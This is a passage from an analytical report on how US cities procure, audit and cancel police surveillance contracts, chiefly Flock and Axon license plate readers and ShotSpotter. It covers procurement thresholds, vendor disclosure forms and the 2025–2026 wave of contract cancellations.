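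The audit therefore changed how Los Angeles buys plate readers, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the number of cameras. The commission now votes on contracts that the police could previously sign with little scrutiny. The new rule delayed Axon's contract by ten weeks at most. Axon, whose alerts the inspector general had examined, won a ten-year deal, while Flock, which had nothing to do with the 161 errors, was still negotiating in early September. The errors probably came from police records, and the complaint about Flock was about data ownership, so the outcome is less unfair than it seems.

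### Officers who misuse the system

In 2026 the Institute for Justice, which is challenging Flock cameras in court, published a database of more than 100 cases of alleged misuse of plate readers, including stalking, wrongful stops and searches unrelated to police work. A Florida sheriff's deputy allegedly used plate readers to track down and pull over a woman after seeing her at a television shoot. A Georgia police chief reportedly tracked a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter hundreds of times.

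A hundred cases is few compared with the millions of searches police run each year, but it is surely an undercount, because an officer who stalks someone is unlikely to enter "stalking" as the reason for a search. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers entered one of three generic terms as the reason for nearly a third of about 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", apparently without being questioned.

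Pasadena Now (2026) reported that an audit of police searches in Flock in Pasadena, California, found no misuse and concluded that the searches had legitimate purposes. This finding is much more reassuring if the auditors compared searches with case files than if they only read the reasons officers entered.

Flock responded to the scandals with a set of changes, which Common Dreams quoted at length. The company said that abuse of its technology "at any level, is unacceptable" and that it had introduced "audit assistance", software that looks for abnormal activity and flags it for an administrator. According to Flock, these reviews had been "associated with arrests" of several officers within weeks. It planned to require the following of all police customers by the end of 2026:

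- Every department must use audit assistance.
- Officers must enter a case code for each search. They can skip this in an emergency, but an administrator must then review the search.

Flock also said it would automatically lock out users whose searches met its definition of abnormal until an administrator had reviewed them. It said it would also reduce the default time it keeps data from 30 days to seven.

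The ACLU called the changes "a thinly veiled PR attempt" and pointed out that officers had easily evaded earlier requirements to give a reason for a search. It also worried that a new "evidence mode", which preserves data when a search is tied to a case, might let police keep much more data than they need as evidence.

The case codes still seem like an improvement, because an auditor can look up a case number and see whether the car had anything to do with the case, but has nothing to check a reason like "investigation" against. Automatic detection should also work well against the most obvious abuse, such as an officer searching for the same plate a hundred times, though it would probably miss an officer who looks up a former partner once.

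The larger weakness is that Flock sends the alerts to an administrator at the customer, who in a small department could be the police chief. That would be little help if the chief is the one doing the stalking, as in the Georgia case. A council could ask Flock to send the alerts to an outside auditor as well, but Flock's announcement doesn't suggest that it would do this by default.

### Do plate readers solve crimes?

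Police and vendors mostly measure success by counting arrests and recovered property. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) credits plate readers with a critical role in 208 arrests in one year and the recovery of about $3 million in property, including 223 stolen vehicles and 10 firearms. The plate readers also helped find a missing man with dementia.

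The 337 vehicles recovered in Los Angeles are stronger evidence, because the number comes from an inspector general who was critical of the program. At that rate, the in-car cameras would recover about 2,000 stolen cars a year. That is a substantial benefit to the owners, many of whom need a car to get to work. But neither count shows how many of the cars police would have found without the cameras.

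In 2024 Flock claimed that police use its technology to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. Police solve well under half of reported crimes, so for the claim to be true, Flock's technology would have to play a part in more than a fifth of the cases they solve. Two Flock employees wrote the study behind the claim. Johnny Nhan, a criminologist who helped oversee the study, later expressed concerns about it.

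The best way to measure the effect of plate readers is to assign them at random and compare places or shifts with and without them. Researchers have done this a few times:

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia (Lum and colleagues, 2011) | 30 crime hot spots, half of them assigned patrols with plate readers | No significant effect on car crime or on crime overall |
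| Mesa, Arizona (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2012) | 117 stretches of road with patrols using plate readers, patrols checking plates by hand, or neither | About eight times as many plates checked as by hand, and more stolen cars found, but no clear drop in car theft from the readers |
| Vallejo, California (Potts, 2018) | Patrol cars with the readers' alerts switched on or off | 140% better at detecting stolen cars, but more than a third of the alerts were misreads |

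These results support a modest version of the case for plate readers, that they help police find stolen cars. The effect in Vallejo was large, although the study's author was a police lieutenant there. None of the three experiments shows that the readers prevent car theft. In Mesa, thefts fell where officers checked plates by hand, possibly because thieves noticed officers moving slowly and looking at cars.

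The experiments are also old, and they mostly tested a few license plate readers on patrol cars. A city with hundreds of fixed cameras might deter more thieves, and detectives can use the stored data to investigate robberies and murders, which a short trial on patrol cars would hardly measure. The experiments therefore don't show whether today's networks work. Cities have bought tens of thousands of cameras without finding out, even though a city installing them in stages could easily choose the first neighborhoods at random.

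### Gunshot detection in Chicago

Chicago's inspector general examined ShotSpotter in August 2021. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunfire. They found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The inspector general also found that some officers had used the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there.

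Some of the other 91%, which critics often treat as false alarms, may have been real gunfire, because a shooter can leave before the police arrive and shell casings are easy to miss in the dark. Even so, police went to tens of thousands of places expecting gunfire and found no evidence of it. The company's claim of 97% accuracy isn't much help, because the company counts an alert as correct unless a police department reports a mistake, and officers who find nothing usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong.

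The inspector general didn't test whether ShotSpotter reduced shootings, but a study by Doucette and colleagues that year did. It compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder or weapons offenses. The sensors may cover only a few neighborhoods in a county, so the study could have missed a local effect. ShotSpotter could also have other benefits, such as getting help to a victim sooner when nobody has called 911.

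### When audits changed what police did

| Audit | Who could act on it | Was a contract decision near? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2020 | The police agencies themselves | No | A policy in Los Angeles, but incomplete vendor agreements six years later |
| Chicago, 2021 | Mayor and police | No, the city had already extended the contract to 2023 | ShotSpotter stayed on until September 2024 |
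| New York, 2022–2024 | Police, and the council by changing the law | No | Most of the first report's advice rejected until the council changed the law |
| Illinois, 2025 | State officials and Flock | No | Flock paused its federal pilot program |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | Police commission | Yes | A new approval rule within days, then a new contract |

In August 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that an audit by his office had found that Flock gave Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois camera data in violation of state law. At about the same time, Flock paused its federal pilot program in Illinois and other states. The audit thus seems to have protected drivers well beyond Illinois, which no city council could have expected to achieve with its own cameras. It had this effect because state law already prohibited the sharing and Flock had thousands of customers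 to reassure.

An auditor's power to give orders seems to matter less than whether someone else is ready to use the findings. New York's inspector general couldn't compel the police to act, but many of the recommendations that police rejected in 2022 resemble requirements the council imposed in 2025. Chicago turned off ShotSpotter only after electing a mayor who had campaigned against it. The inspector general's audit had given opponents a number to use before then, though it's hard to say how much this contributed.

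An approaching contract decision probably helps an audit have an effect, because the system won't keep running unless officials act. The deadline may also have rushed the LAPD. Its Axon contract covered body cameras and Tasers as well as plate readers, and a department that needs new Tasers can't easily postpone the whole purchase to study one feature. A council that wants an audit to affect its decision would have to order it well before the renewal date and, if possible, vote on the plate readers separately.

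Five audits are too few to prove any of this, and all five attracted attention. Many others probably changed nothing, or led a chief to fix a problem quietly.

In Minnesota, state law determines part of the response to an audit. Police must arrange an independent audit of their plate reader data every two years and make the results public. If the state's commissioner of administration finds a pattern of substantial violations, the police department must turn off its plate readers until the commissioner allows their use again.

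## Interviews and document studies on purchasing rules

Most of those audits examined systems that police were already using. Purchasing rules apply earlier, when a city can still ask for better terms or choose another product. But cities can buy things in several ways, and some give little opportunity for questions.

### What city buyers said

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 about how their cities buy AI. The researchers started with people they already knew and asked them for introductions, because city employees can be wary of academics they've never met. They invited eight cities, and seven agreed. They checked the interviews against the cities' purchasing handbooks where they could get them.

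Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. Most were in technology or innovation departments, and none worked for the police. The interviews covered a wide range of systems, including chatbots and snowplow routing as well as plate readers and gunshot detection. The study is therefore good evidence of how purchasing rules can let a system through without review, but it can't show how often this happens with police purchases or how small towns buy things.

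Employees described six steps in a competitive purchase: a department works out what it needs, the city publishes a request for proposals, staff score the replies, the city and the winner agree on a contract, the department starts using the system, and someone oversees it afterward. For one technology purchase, ten employees scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. Some cities also put every contract to a council vote, while others didn't require one.

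The request for proposals lets a city ask how well a system works, and the contract lets it forbid certain uses. Many purchases skip one or both:

| How the city gets the system | Steps it can skip | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition | None | Negotiated terms, often based on the city's own template |
| Purchase below a cost threshold | Request for proposals, scoring, negotiation | The vendor's |
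| Donation or free service | The same, unless the city also reviews gifts | Usually the vendor's |
| Piggybacking on another government's contract | Request for proposals, scoring, often negotiation | Those the other government agreed to |

A procurement director explained that cost thresholds exist to "triage risk", using price as a proxy for risk. This makes sense for office supplies, where the worst likely outcome is wasted money, but not for surveillance. In one city, the technology department had little idea what other departments were buying below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars. One city employee believed their city had never bought any AI, although colleagues said it had.

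Gifts can avoid review in the same way. Johnson and colleagues cite New Orleans, which got predictive policing software from Palantir as a "philanthropic gift". But cities can choose to review gifts, and at least one of the seven cities sent donations through the same central review as purchases.

The study concludes that cities acquire most AI without a formal competition. That may be true if every acquisition counts equally, whether it is a free chatbot account or a camera network, but 19 interviews can't establish it. Surveillance systems often cost enough to need a council vote, so for them piggybacking on another government's contract may matter more than the spending thresholds below which cities can skip a formal competition.

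### Who can say no

In one of the cities, the police and the public schools had long had enough autonomy to buy software without consulting the technology department. In another, every department had to request a technology review first. Only one interviewee described the first arrangement, so it's unclear how common it is. Where it exists, the council may be the only body outside the police that reviews a surveillance purchase, and possibly nobody outside the police reviews purchases below the cost threshold.

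Three of the cities had set up a separate review for AI, which could also cover free tools and donations. These reviews helped most when the reviewer could block a purchase. In one city, where a council policy made the AI review mandatory, the technology director asked a vendor for basic information on its model's performance. The vendor said the information was "proprietary", and the director refused to buy the product. Reviewers in some other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

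Cities with surveillance ordinances already had procedures for reviewing some kinds of AI, including ways to involve the community, and cities with privacy staff adapted their existing questions. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more positively about AI for policing. The policies themselves may not explain this difference, because cities where surveillance was already a concern were probably more likely to adopt them.

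### One contract in Flagstaff

Flagstaff, Arizona, left an unusually complete record of how it bought its Flock cameras. In June 2024 the police wanted to buy cameras and software for $124,100 plus fees and taxes. The city joined a contract that Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, had competitively awarded to Flock, rather than asking for bids itself.

The City of Flagstaff's *Cooperative Purchase Contract* (2024) applied Tempe's terms and price list to Flagstaff. The agreement would last as long as Tempe's and renew automatically whenever Tempe's did, unless Flagstaff gave notice, so a decision in Tempe could extend Flagstaff's surveillance contract. Flagstaff's city manager could approve price increases of less than $50,000 without the council's approval.

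The City of Flagstaff's *City Council Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the purchase went to the council as one of eight items on the June 18 consent agenda, along with janitorial services and the painting of water tanks. The council approved all eight in a single 7–0 vote.

The minutes record no questions about the cameras, but later in the same meeting the council debated cooperative purchasing for police radios. A speaker complained that the city had approved nearly $5 million in related purchases over two years without competitive bids, shutting out local businesses. Staff answered that any company could have bid on the state contract they were using, and that some of the old radios were failing. The council voted 6 to 1 to buy the radios, for up to $183,073. Members and staff agreed that future radio purchases should ideally go through a local competition. So the council understood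 the exception it was using, but saw it as a question of fairness to sellers.

In September 2025, the City of Flagstaff's *First Amendment Flock Safety Cooperative Purchase Contract* (2025) proposed a renewal covering 12 months and 36 cameras for $112,000. The city manager later explained that the charter required the council to consider it because the price was above $100,000. The cameras averaged about $3,100 each, so leaving out four would have brought the price just under the limit.

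The Flagstaff Police Department's *City of Flagstaff ALPR Discussion* (2025) notes that this time the council also had a citizens' petition. At a work session on October 28, 36 people spoke against the cameras and nine in favor, according to the City of Flagstaff's *City Council Special Meeting/Work Session Minutes* (2025). The city manager said that the contract had not seemed controversial at first. Both prices were above the $100,000 threshold, which ensured that the council voted each time, but it held a debate only the second time, apparently because of the petition and wider public concern about Flock.

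Even then, they got some inaccurate information. The city's chief information officer told them that the system used machine learning only to recognize license plates. But the list of features attached to the proposed renewal included searches by a vehicle's make, color, and details such as bumper stickers and roof racks. It also included statewide and nationwide lookup, although the police chief said the national search was turned off.

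Flagstaff's cameras stayed on after the council failed to approve a renewal in September, just as Sacramento's gunshot sensors had stayed on after their contract expired. According to the minutes, the cameras were operating "under the terms of the expired contract", but the renewal document gives September 2027 as the end of the underlying Tempe contract. Perhaps only the year that Flagstaff had paid for was over. In December, the council voted to end the contract.

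### Thresholds and borrowed competitions elsewhere

In Denver, a cost threshold helped the mayor keep a camera system that the council had voted against. The council must approve contracts of $500,000 or more. In May 2025 it unanimously rejected a two-year extension for the city's 111 Flock cameras, after the mayor's office had responded to a strong public reaction by asking members to vote it down. Government Technology reported that the office approved a new contract that summer for just under $500,000. In October the office extended the contract again at no cost.

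Axios' *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal* (2025) explains that neither extension needed a vote. No document shows that anyone chose the first price to avoid the council, but it would be quite a coincidence if no one did. The free extension shows even more clearly why price is a poor measure of risk, because the same 111 cameras went from almost half a million dollars to free.

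Officials can also ask for a council vote on a contract below the threshold. Denver's mayor asked for one in March 2026 on a one-year, $150,000 contract for 50 Axon license plate readers. The council approved it 7 to 6, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Members had debated whether to wait until the city's surveillance task force could draft rules for the cameras.

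A city that buys through a cooperative contract relies on another government to have compared the options. In *Standard Purchasing Resolution 4* (Bruner, Maleszyk and colleagues, 2023), city staff in Troy, Michigan, asked the council to waive bidding for 25 Flock plate readers, at $74,050 for the first year and $66,000 for the second. They relied on a contract negotiated through OMNIA Partners, which pools the purchasing of public agencies. That contract was with a reseller and covered information technology products in general, so the bidding for it may never have compared one plate reader with another.

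Troy's council still had to approve the purchase. A cooperative contract can spare a small city a bidding process it may not have the staff to run, and get it a price that a bigger group of buyers negotiated. But the city loses a chance to write down its own requirements, such as how long the vendor may keep the data.

A city can also skip competition by declaring that only one company can supply what it wants. Savannah, Georgia, used this "sole source" route for a $193,500 purchase with four optional renewal years. The city's purchasing record is titled *Flock Safety Camera System*. Several other companies sell plate readers, but if the city defined its need by brand name, only Flock could meet it.

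An oversight ordinance can fill part of the gap. In September 2025, staff at the City of Berkeley (2025) recommended buying Flock video cameras through a cooperative contract, which they said met the city's requirements for competition. The ordinance had required a report on the technology, which the council had accepted in July, so the purchase received a surveillance review even though it skipped the bidding. This fits what Johnson's interviewees said about ordinances and suggests that a review works best if it applies whichever way the city buys.

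### What vendors disclose when asked

Buyers who know little about AI often learn about it from the people selling it. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives strongly influenced how cities understood a product's benefits and risks. One team that bought a chatbot never discussed with the vendor whether the chatbot's answers might be wrong. This helps explain why a city might accept a vendor's account of what the city needs, but it isn't evidence that vendors create the demand for surveillance.

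The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies that began in 2023, offers cities an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions to ask about a system, including what data the vendor trained it on, how well it performs and where it works badly. More than 300 public bodies have used the FactSheet.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms completed by vendors and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies (*Disclosure or Marketing?*). Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on how much they disclosed. Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. Vendors typically wrote that they had used "proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed.

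The forms were no better on performance. Twenty-one gave no results, though 18 of these named or described a measure. Others gave a number that a buyer couldn't check, such as 90% accuracy in the company's own tests. None of the results came from a publicly available dataset, so a city couldn't use them to compare two products. For a plate reader, a useful answer would include how often it misreads plates at night or at high speed. Police in Vallejo had to run their own experiment to measure misreads.

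The interviews suggest several reasons for this. The coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. They also worry about competitors, who can get documents through public records requests. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Some vendors can't answer because they built their product on another company's AI model and don't know how that company trained it. Vendors may also fear the legal consequences of what they put in writing. Asking the same questions more firmly would help when vendors treat the forms as advertisements, but not when they don't have the answer.

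Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation with vendors, because a city can follow up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that people review the system's output to prevent bias, for example, the city can ask who does this and how. One public employee said that a vendor gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted that the question wasn't a trap. The researchers advise cities to combine the form with independent audits, trials and their own tests, and they told the coalition not to certify products based on the answers alone. Their advice is more credible because they volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders.

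The results may not apply directly to police surveillance. The vendors in the interviews sold products such as survey analysis and tools for evaluating proposals, and none clearly sold cameras or gunshot sensors to police. Vendors must also complete a form to join the coalition, so companies that don't want to join may disclose even less. Three researchers worked on both this study and the one with 19 city employees, so the two aren't fully independent.

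Johnson's interviews do include one example from policing and one from a related technology. A city asked the vendor of its gunshot detection system to help check whether the system was still effective. The vendor provided no results or guidance, so the staff had to invent their own measures. A drone company was more open about the conditions in which its autonomous flight worked poorly, and the city changed its use policy to avoid those conditions.

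### Contract terms that could restrain use

The coalition also publishes model contract terms that require vendors to fix AI failures and let governments monitor and audit performance. Once signed, these terms bind the vendor, while its answers on a form may not. Most of the cities in Johnson's study planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. A city that piggybacks usually doesn't get such terms, because it accepts a contract that someone else has already negotiated. It can still ask for changes, as Flagstaff did, but the process doesn't require it to.

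Several cities have obtained terms that could limit surveillance:

| Term | Cities that obtained it | Evidence of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| City owns the data | Denver, from Axon | Some vendors refused to give cities data collected about their own residents or employees |
| Limits on searches and sharing | Denver, from Flock | An officer can give a false reason for a search |
| Audit access | Denver has regular reviews of Axon | Vendors often provided no performance results after a system was in use |
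| Exit without penalty | Flagstaff could leave with 30 days' notice | Troy faced a fee for leaving early |
| No training of the vendor's AI on city data | Dunwoody, Georgia, from Flock | Several vendors refused |
| City approval of new features | None of these cities | Some vendors wouldn't let cities opt out |

Giving a city ownership of its data does little unless the contract also limits what the vendor may do with the data. Berkeley's proposed agreement with Flock gave the city ownership but let the company keep anonymized data forever. Los Angeles also had a dispute with Flock over who owned the city's data. According to CBS News, Denver's contract with Axon gives the city "full and exclusive ownership" and requires the company to delete data after 21 days unless police need them for an active investigation.

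Denver also got unusual concessions from Flock for the free extension that ran until March 2026. CBS News reported that the company agreed to pay $100,000 for any breach or improper release of the city's data. It also agreed to allow searches only for certain crimes, and to allow none related to immigration or reproductive health care. The payment is more than Berkeley could have recovered for any one of its Flock programs under its proposed agreement. But Denver would have to discover an improper release to collect, and Mountain View took more than a year to notice that outsiders were searching its cameras.

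Dunwoody's agreement with Flock addresses part of this problem. Flock must tell the city about any security breach and can't use the city's data to train computer models, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). The duty to report breaches probably wouldn't cover an officer elsewhere who has permission to search the cameras but does so for a bad reason.

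A city can also use a contract renewal to restrict its own police. When Oklahoma City's council voted 5 to 3 to renew its Flock contract, it added an amendment limiting officers' access to the data, according to *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* in the Oklahoma City Free Press. A use policy could set the same limits, but the police can often rewrite a policy on their own.

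Denver and Dunwoody got better terms after residents objected and the vendor risked losing the contract. Public opposition may strengthen a city's bargaining position more than any purchasing rule does. Competition can also help. Boulder, Colorado, invited competing bids for license plate readers while its lawyers and those of its current provider drafted stronger data protections.

A city's threat to leave a vendor is more convincing if leaving is easy. One city in Johnson's study stopped paying for Zoom because it didn't like the company's AI notetaker, and it could do so easily because other video services exist. Flagstaff's 30-day exit gave it a similar freedom. Troy would have had to pay a fee to end its two-year agreement early, and it wouldn't have kept the cameras because Flock owned them.

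None of these cities obtained the right to approve new features, which may be the most important term missing from their contracts. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had added AI to products the cities already had under contract, and some found the new features hard to turn off. Most of the examples involved office software, but a software update can also give a camera new abilities long after the council voted on it. Because the update isn't a new purchase, no cost threshold applies and nobody has to request bids. A contract could require new recognition features to stay off until the council approves them.

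## The contract cancellations of 2025 and 2026

A vendor that doesn't expect to lose a city's contract has little reason to offer better terms. Flock used to lose few contracts. Between June 2025 and October 2026, however, more than 280 local governments cancelled or abandoned agreements for license plate readers, almost all with Flock and most after the start of August 2026. The cancellations are an unplanned test of whether local governments can undo the spread of a system that their own purchases created.

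### Counting the cancellations

In August 2026 the Institute for Justice (2026) launched a database of local governments that had cancelled or not renewed a plate reader contract since the start of 2025. The database had 284 entries by October 22. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company.

The *Flock Termination Tracker*, kept by the Oakland anti-surveillance group Secure Justice, covers only Flock but goes back to 2021. It also counts suspensions and includes institutions as well as local governments. Around the start of September, TechSpot (2026) reported that the group had counted 214 cities and counties, 90 of them in August.

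Secure Justice has the lower total despite its looser definition because the two totals come from different dates. The Institute has 165 entries dated through the end of August, fewer than Secure Justice had by then, as expected from the Institute's stricter definition.

| Date of cancellation | Entries in the Institute's database |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 |
| January–June 2026 | 36 |
| July 2026 | 22 |
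| August 2026 | 86 |
| September 2026 | 89 |
| October 1–22, 2026 | 30 |

The two counts also agree closely on the summer. Secure Justice counted 90 for August, about four times its July figure, and the Institute counted 86 for August and 22 for July. The counts probably rely on many of the same news reports, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the jump in August was real.

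The pace of cancellations in October was about half that of September, either because they were slowing or because the Institute hadn't yet found the latest cases. They continued in November. On November 9 the council in Columbia, Missouri, voted 5 to 2 not to renew its contract with Flock after dozens of residents urged it to drop the company, as Matos (2026) reported in *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*.

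The database has some mistakes. Newburgh, New York, appears in both September and October, and Newport, Kentucky, appears twice for the same pilot program, so the database covers at most 282 different places. In one entry, the sheriff of "Sumpter County, Michigan" ended a free trial. The place seems to be Sumpter Township. Michigan Public's *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the township's police department announced the decision.

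The Institute's list also omits cancellations in Fort Wayne, Indiana; Duluth, Minnesota; and Wilmington, Delaware, all of which appear in the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, last updated on November 18. The Institute may have excluded some of these because the city switched companies or only paused, but the true number is probably somewhat higher than 282.

### A small share of Flock's customers

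Flock has said that about 7,000 agencies use its cameras, and it told TechSpot that more than 5,000 communities use its products. Dividing the 282 places by each number gives a range:

$$\frac{282}{7{,}000} \approx 4.0\% \qquad\qquad \frac{282}{5{,}000} \approx 5.6\%$$

Roughly one customer in twenty has left. The figure can't be much more precise, partly because cancellations and customers are counted differently. Five agencies in eastern Wisconsin that issued a joint statement about leaving have five entries in the list of cancellations, while the police and the sheriff in Gunnison, Colorado, share one. Fifteen entries are for contracts that ended before the cameras were in use, and Flock may never have counted those places as customers. The figure also gives a village with two cameras the same weight as El Paso, which shut down 150.

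Advocates also keep both lists. The Institute for Justice is suing over license plate readers in Norfolk and San Jose, and a rising count of cancellations helps its campaign. But each entry links to a source, and the company hasn't published its own list.

In response, Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki told reporters that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals "by approximately 10 to one" so far in 2026. The company did not disclose how many new customers it had.

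Flock's claim of ten new cities for every nonrenewal depends on what it counts as a nonrenewal. The Institute's database has 144 entries for January to August 2026. Ten times that would be more than 1,400 new cities in eight months, over a quarter of all the communities the company says it serves. But only 34 of the 144 were cases where a government let a contract expire or stopped funding it. Most of the rest were early terminations. If Flock counted only the 34, it would have needed about 340 new cities, which is much more plausible. The ratio could then be accurate but omit most of the contracts Flock lost.

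Flock laid off 28% of its staff on December 2, 2026, citing slower growth that year (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*). The layoffs may have affected more than 350 people and followed cuts in October (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). Flock's leaders told employees that the past year had been "the most challenging we've faced" (Holt, 2026, *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*). By this account the company was still growing, though, and none of this shows that its network has shrunk.

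### Who decided, and what reasons they gave

The Institute describes each cancellation in about a sentence, which is enough detail to sort the 30 entries from October 2026 by who made the decision.

| Who decided | Entries |
|---|---|
| City council, county board or similar elected body | 14 |
| Sheriff | 5 |
| Police chief | 3 |
| Mayor | 2 |
| Unclear ("the city decided") | 6 |

Elected bodies made about half of the decisions, including Newburgh's duplicate. The Institute says the council in Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6 to 1 to end the contract, but the ACLU says the council voted to support the mayor's cancellation. Who made the decision may therefore be uncertain even in some cases that look clear.

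More surprisingly, police chiefs and sheriffs gave up their own cameras in at least eight cases. A sheriff generally has no boss who could order this. In Nelson County, Virginia, the sheriff's office said it had weighed the benefits against "the concerns expressed by the citizens we are sworn to protect". Some police leaders evidently still wanted the technology. The chief in Martinsville, Virginia, announced in September that the contract would expire at the end of 2026 and said "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system".

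The reasons are harder to sort, because many entries give more than one. Taking the main reason in each gives:

| Main stated reason | Entries |
|---|---|
| Residents' objections or loss of public trust | 12 |
| Privacy or control over the data | 5 |
| Cost or usefulness | 4 |
| Misuse or a wrongful arrest | 2 |
| Flock's officials missed a meeting with the county | 1 |
| None given | 6 |

The categories of residents' objections and privacy overlap, since residents objected mostly on privacy grounds. Greenport, New York, could also fit another category. The village acted after vandalism and intense public debate, but a police sergeant said the cameras didn't fit "operational needs".

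The summaries also differ depending on who wrote them. Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, ended their contracts in 2025, and the Institute cites community pushback. EFF says that officials there asked for evidence that the cameras worked and received none. Both could be right, since a council may cancel for two reasons and mention only the less controversial one.

### Why so many left in August

Immigration enforcement was an early cause of the cancellations. In February 2026, Michigan Public linked the local campaigns to the Trump administration's escalating immigration crackdown and to fears that camera data was helping it. Mountain View canceled its contract the same month over unauthorized access. Five of the Institute's 29 entries from February to June mention access by ICE or other federal agencies, compared with only one of the 227 entries since July.

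The summaries surely miss some cases. The Institute's entry for Albany, California, doesn't mention immigration, although residents and council members discussed it at length. But many of the later cancellations came from conservative places that are unlikely to have acted mainly to protect immigrants. On August 26, Tempe, Arizona, where about 63% of voters back Democrats, turned off its cameras. Cave Creek, a nearby town that leans Republican, did the same three hours later, according to Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. Fear of deportations may have prompted the first cancellations, but it doesn't explain why they increased so much in August.

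**Misuse by police officers** fits the timing better. That month a Washington Post investigation, which Gioino cites, found that more than 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, in some cases to track former partners. The Institute published its own database of abuses on August 12. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges, and there were several cases near Atlanta, including one involving eight officers in DeKalb County, according to The Record. People can object to an officer using public cameras to stalk someone whatever their views on immigration.

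Tempe ended its contract even though its monthly audits had found no misuse. Its mayor, Corey Woods, acknowledged that the cameras had helped the police but said that "the risk of misuse is too great". The clean audits probably weren't enough because they could cover only the city's own officers, and people were worried about officers elsewhere.

**Organized campaigns** mattered in some towns. The Institute says that activists persuaded Elkton, Virginia, to cancel, and that Harrisonburg's council acted after members of DeFlock Harrisonburg spoke. *Local Communities Are Winning Against ALPR Surveillance* (Hamid 2025), a review of the year's campaigns for EFF, found that the successful ones had a motivated champion on the city council. The ACLU offers a toolkit, and its Massachusetts affiliate wrote to municipal leaders across the state. Hundreds of people protested at Flock's annual conference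 in Atlanta in mid-August.

But activists had been campaigning for more than a year before August. They may have been better organized by then, or more people may have been ready to listen. An advocacy group also has an obvious incentive to attribute results to activism.

**State action** came too late to have started the wave of cancellations, or to explain most of those in August. Florida's order against cameras on state roads and Texas's halt to state funding came in the last four days of the month. Of the 205 entries since the start of August, 11 cite a state's policy or the loss of state funding. The orders probably influenced other places, such as El Paso, whose cameras the state had paid for. They help to explain why cancellations continued at a similar rate in September.

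Contract timing explains little about the cancellations. The Institute labels about 70% of the entries on the list early terminations. A few of these labels look wrong, such as the one for Erlanger, Kentucky, which voted "not to renew", but most governments still didn't wait for their contracts to run out. An approaching deadline can force a council to vote, as it did in Los Angeles, but public anger evidently can too.

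Berkeley's police oversight board warned the council in a letter that a city's leverage "is highest before signing", because police come to depend on the platform and switching becomes expensive (City of Berkeley, 2026). That may be true of a department that runs drones, cameras and case files through one company, but leaving seems to be fairly easy for a town with a few plate readers.

*Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) links cancellations in several cities, including Flagstaff, to the backlash over a television commercial. Amazon's Ring advertised a feature for finding lost dogs during the Super Bowl in February 2026, which led to a backlash against Ring's planned partnership with Flock, although Flock had nothing to do with the ad. But Flagstaff's council had already voted in December. The Institute has seven entries for January, five for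 February and four for March, so the ad's effect, if any, was small or delayed.

Theft and vandalism also contributed to the cancellations. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew the contract after someone stole half of the county's cameras. Winona, also in Minnesota, declined to replace its stolen cameras.

Local governments seem to have cancelled plate reader contracts partly because their neighbors did, much as police chiefs had bought the readers partly because neighboring departments had them. Springfield, Oregon, cancelled after revelations in Eugene, next door. Fourteen of the 86 entries for August are towns in Massachusetts, which has about 2% of the country's population. This clustering doesn't prove that the towns copied each other, because neighboring towns also share news outlets and activists. Still, the most likely explanation is that the misuse cases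 gave people of both parties a reason to object, and that each cancellation then made the next one easier to propose.

### The places with oversight ordinances

Very few of the 282 places on the Institute's list had an oversight ordinance. The ACLU says that more than 26 cities have adopted one based on its model. Even if 26 of those cities had cancelled their contracts, they would make up only 9% of the list, and most have not cancelled. Cambridge, Massachusetts, is on the list, but Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley, San Francisco, San Diego and Detroit are not.

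Cambridge had approved its cameras through one of the more thorough review processes. The City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) mentions concerns about a "previously approved deployment" and many meetings with the company. According to the Institute, the city ended its contract after a "breach of trust" by Flock. The city's ordinance may have made council members quicker to notice and object, but Eugene and Flagstaff cancelled the same month, and neither is known for having such a law.

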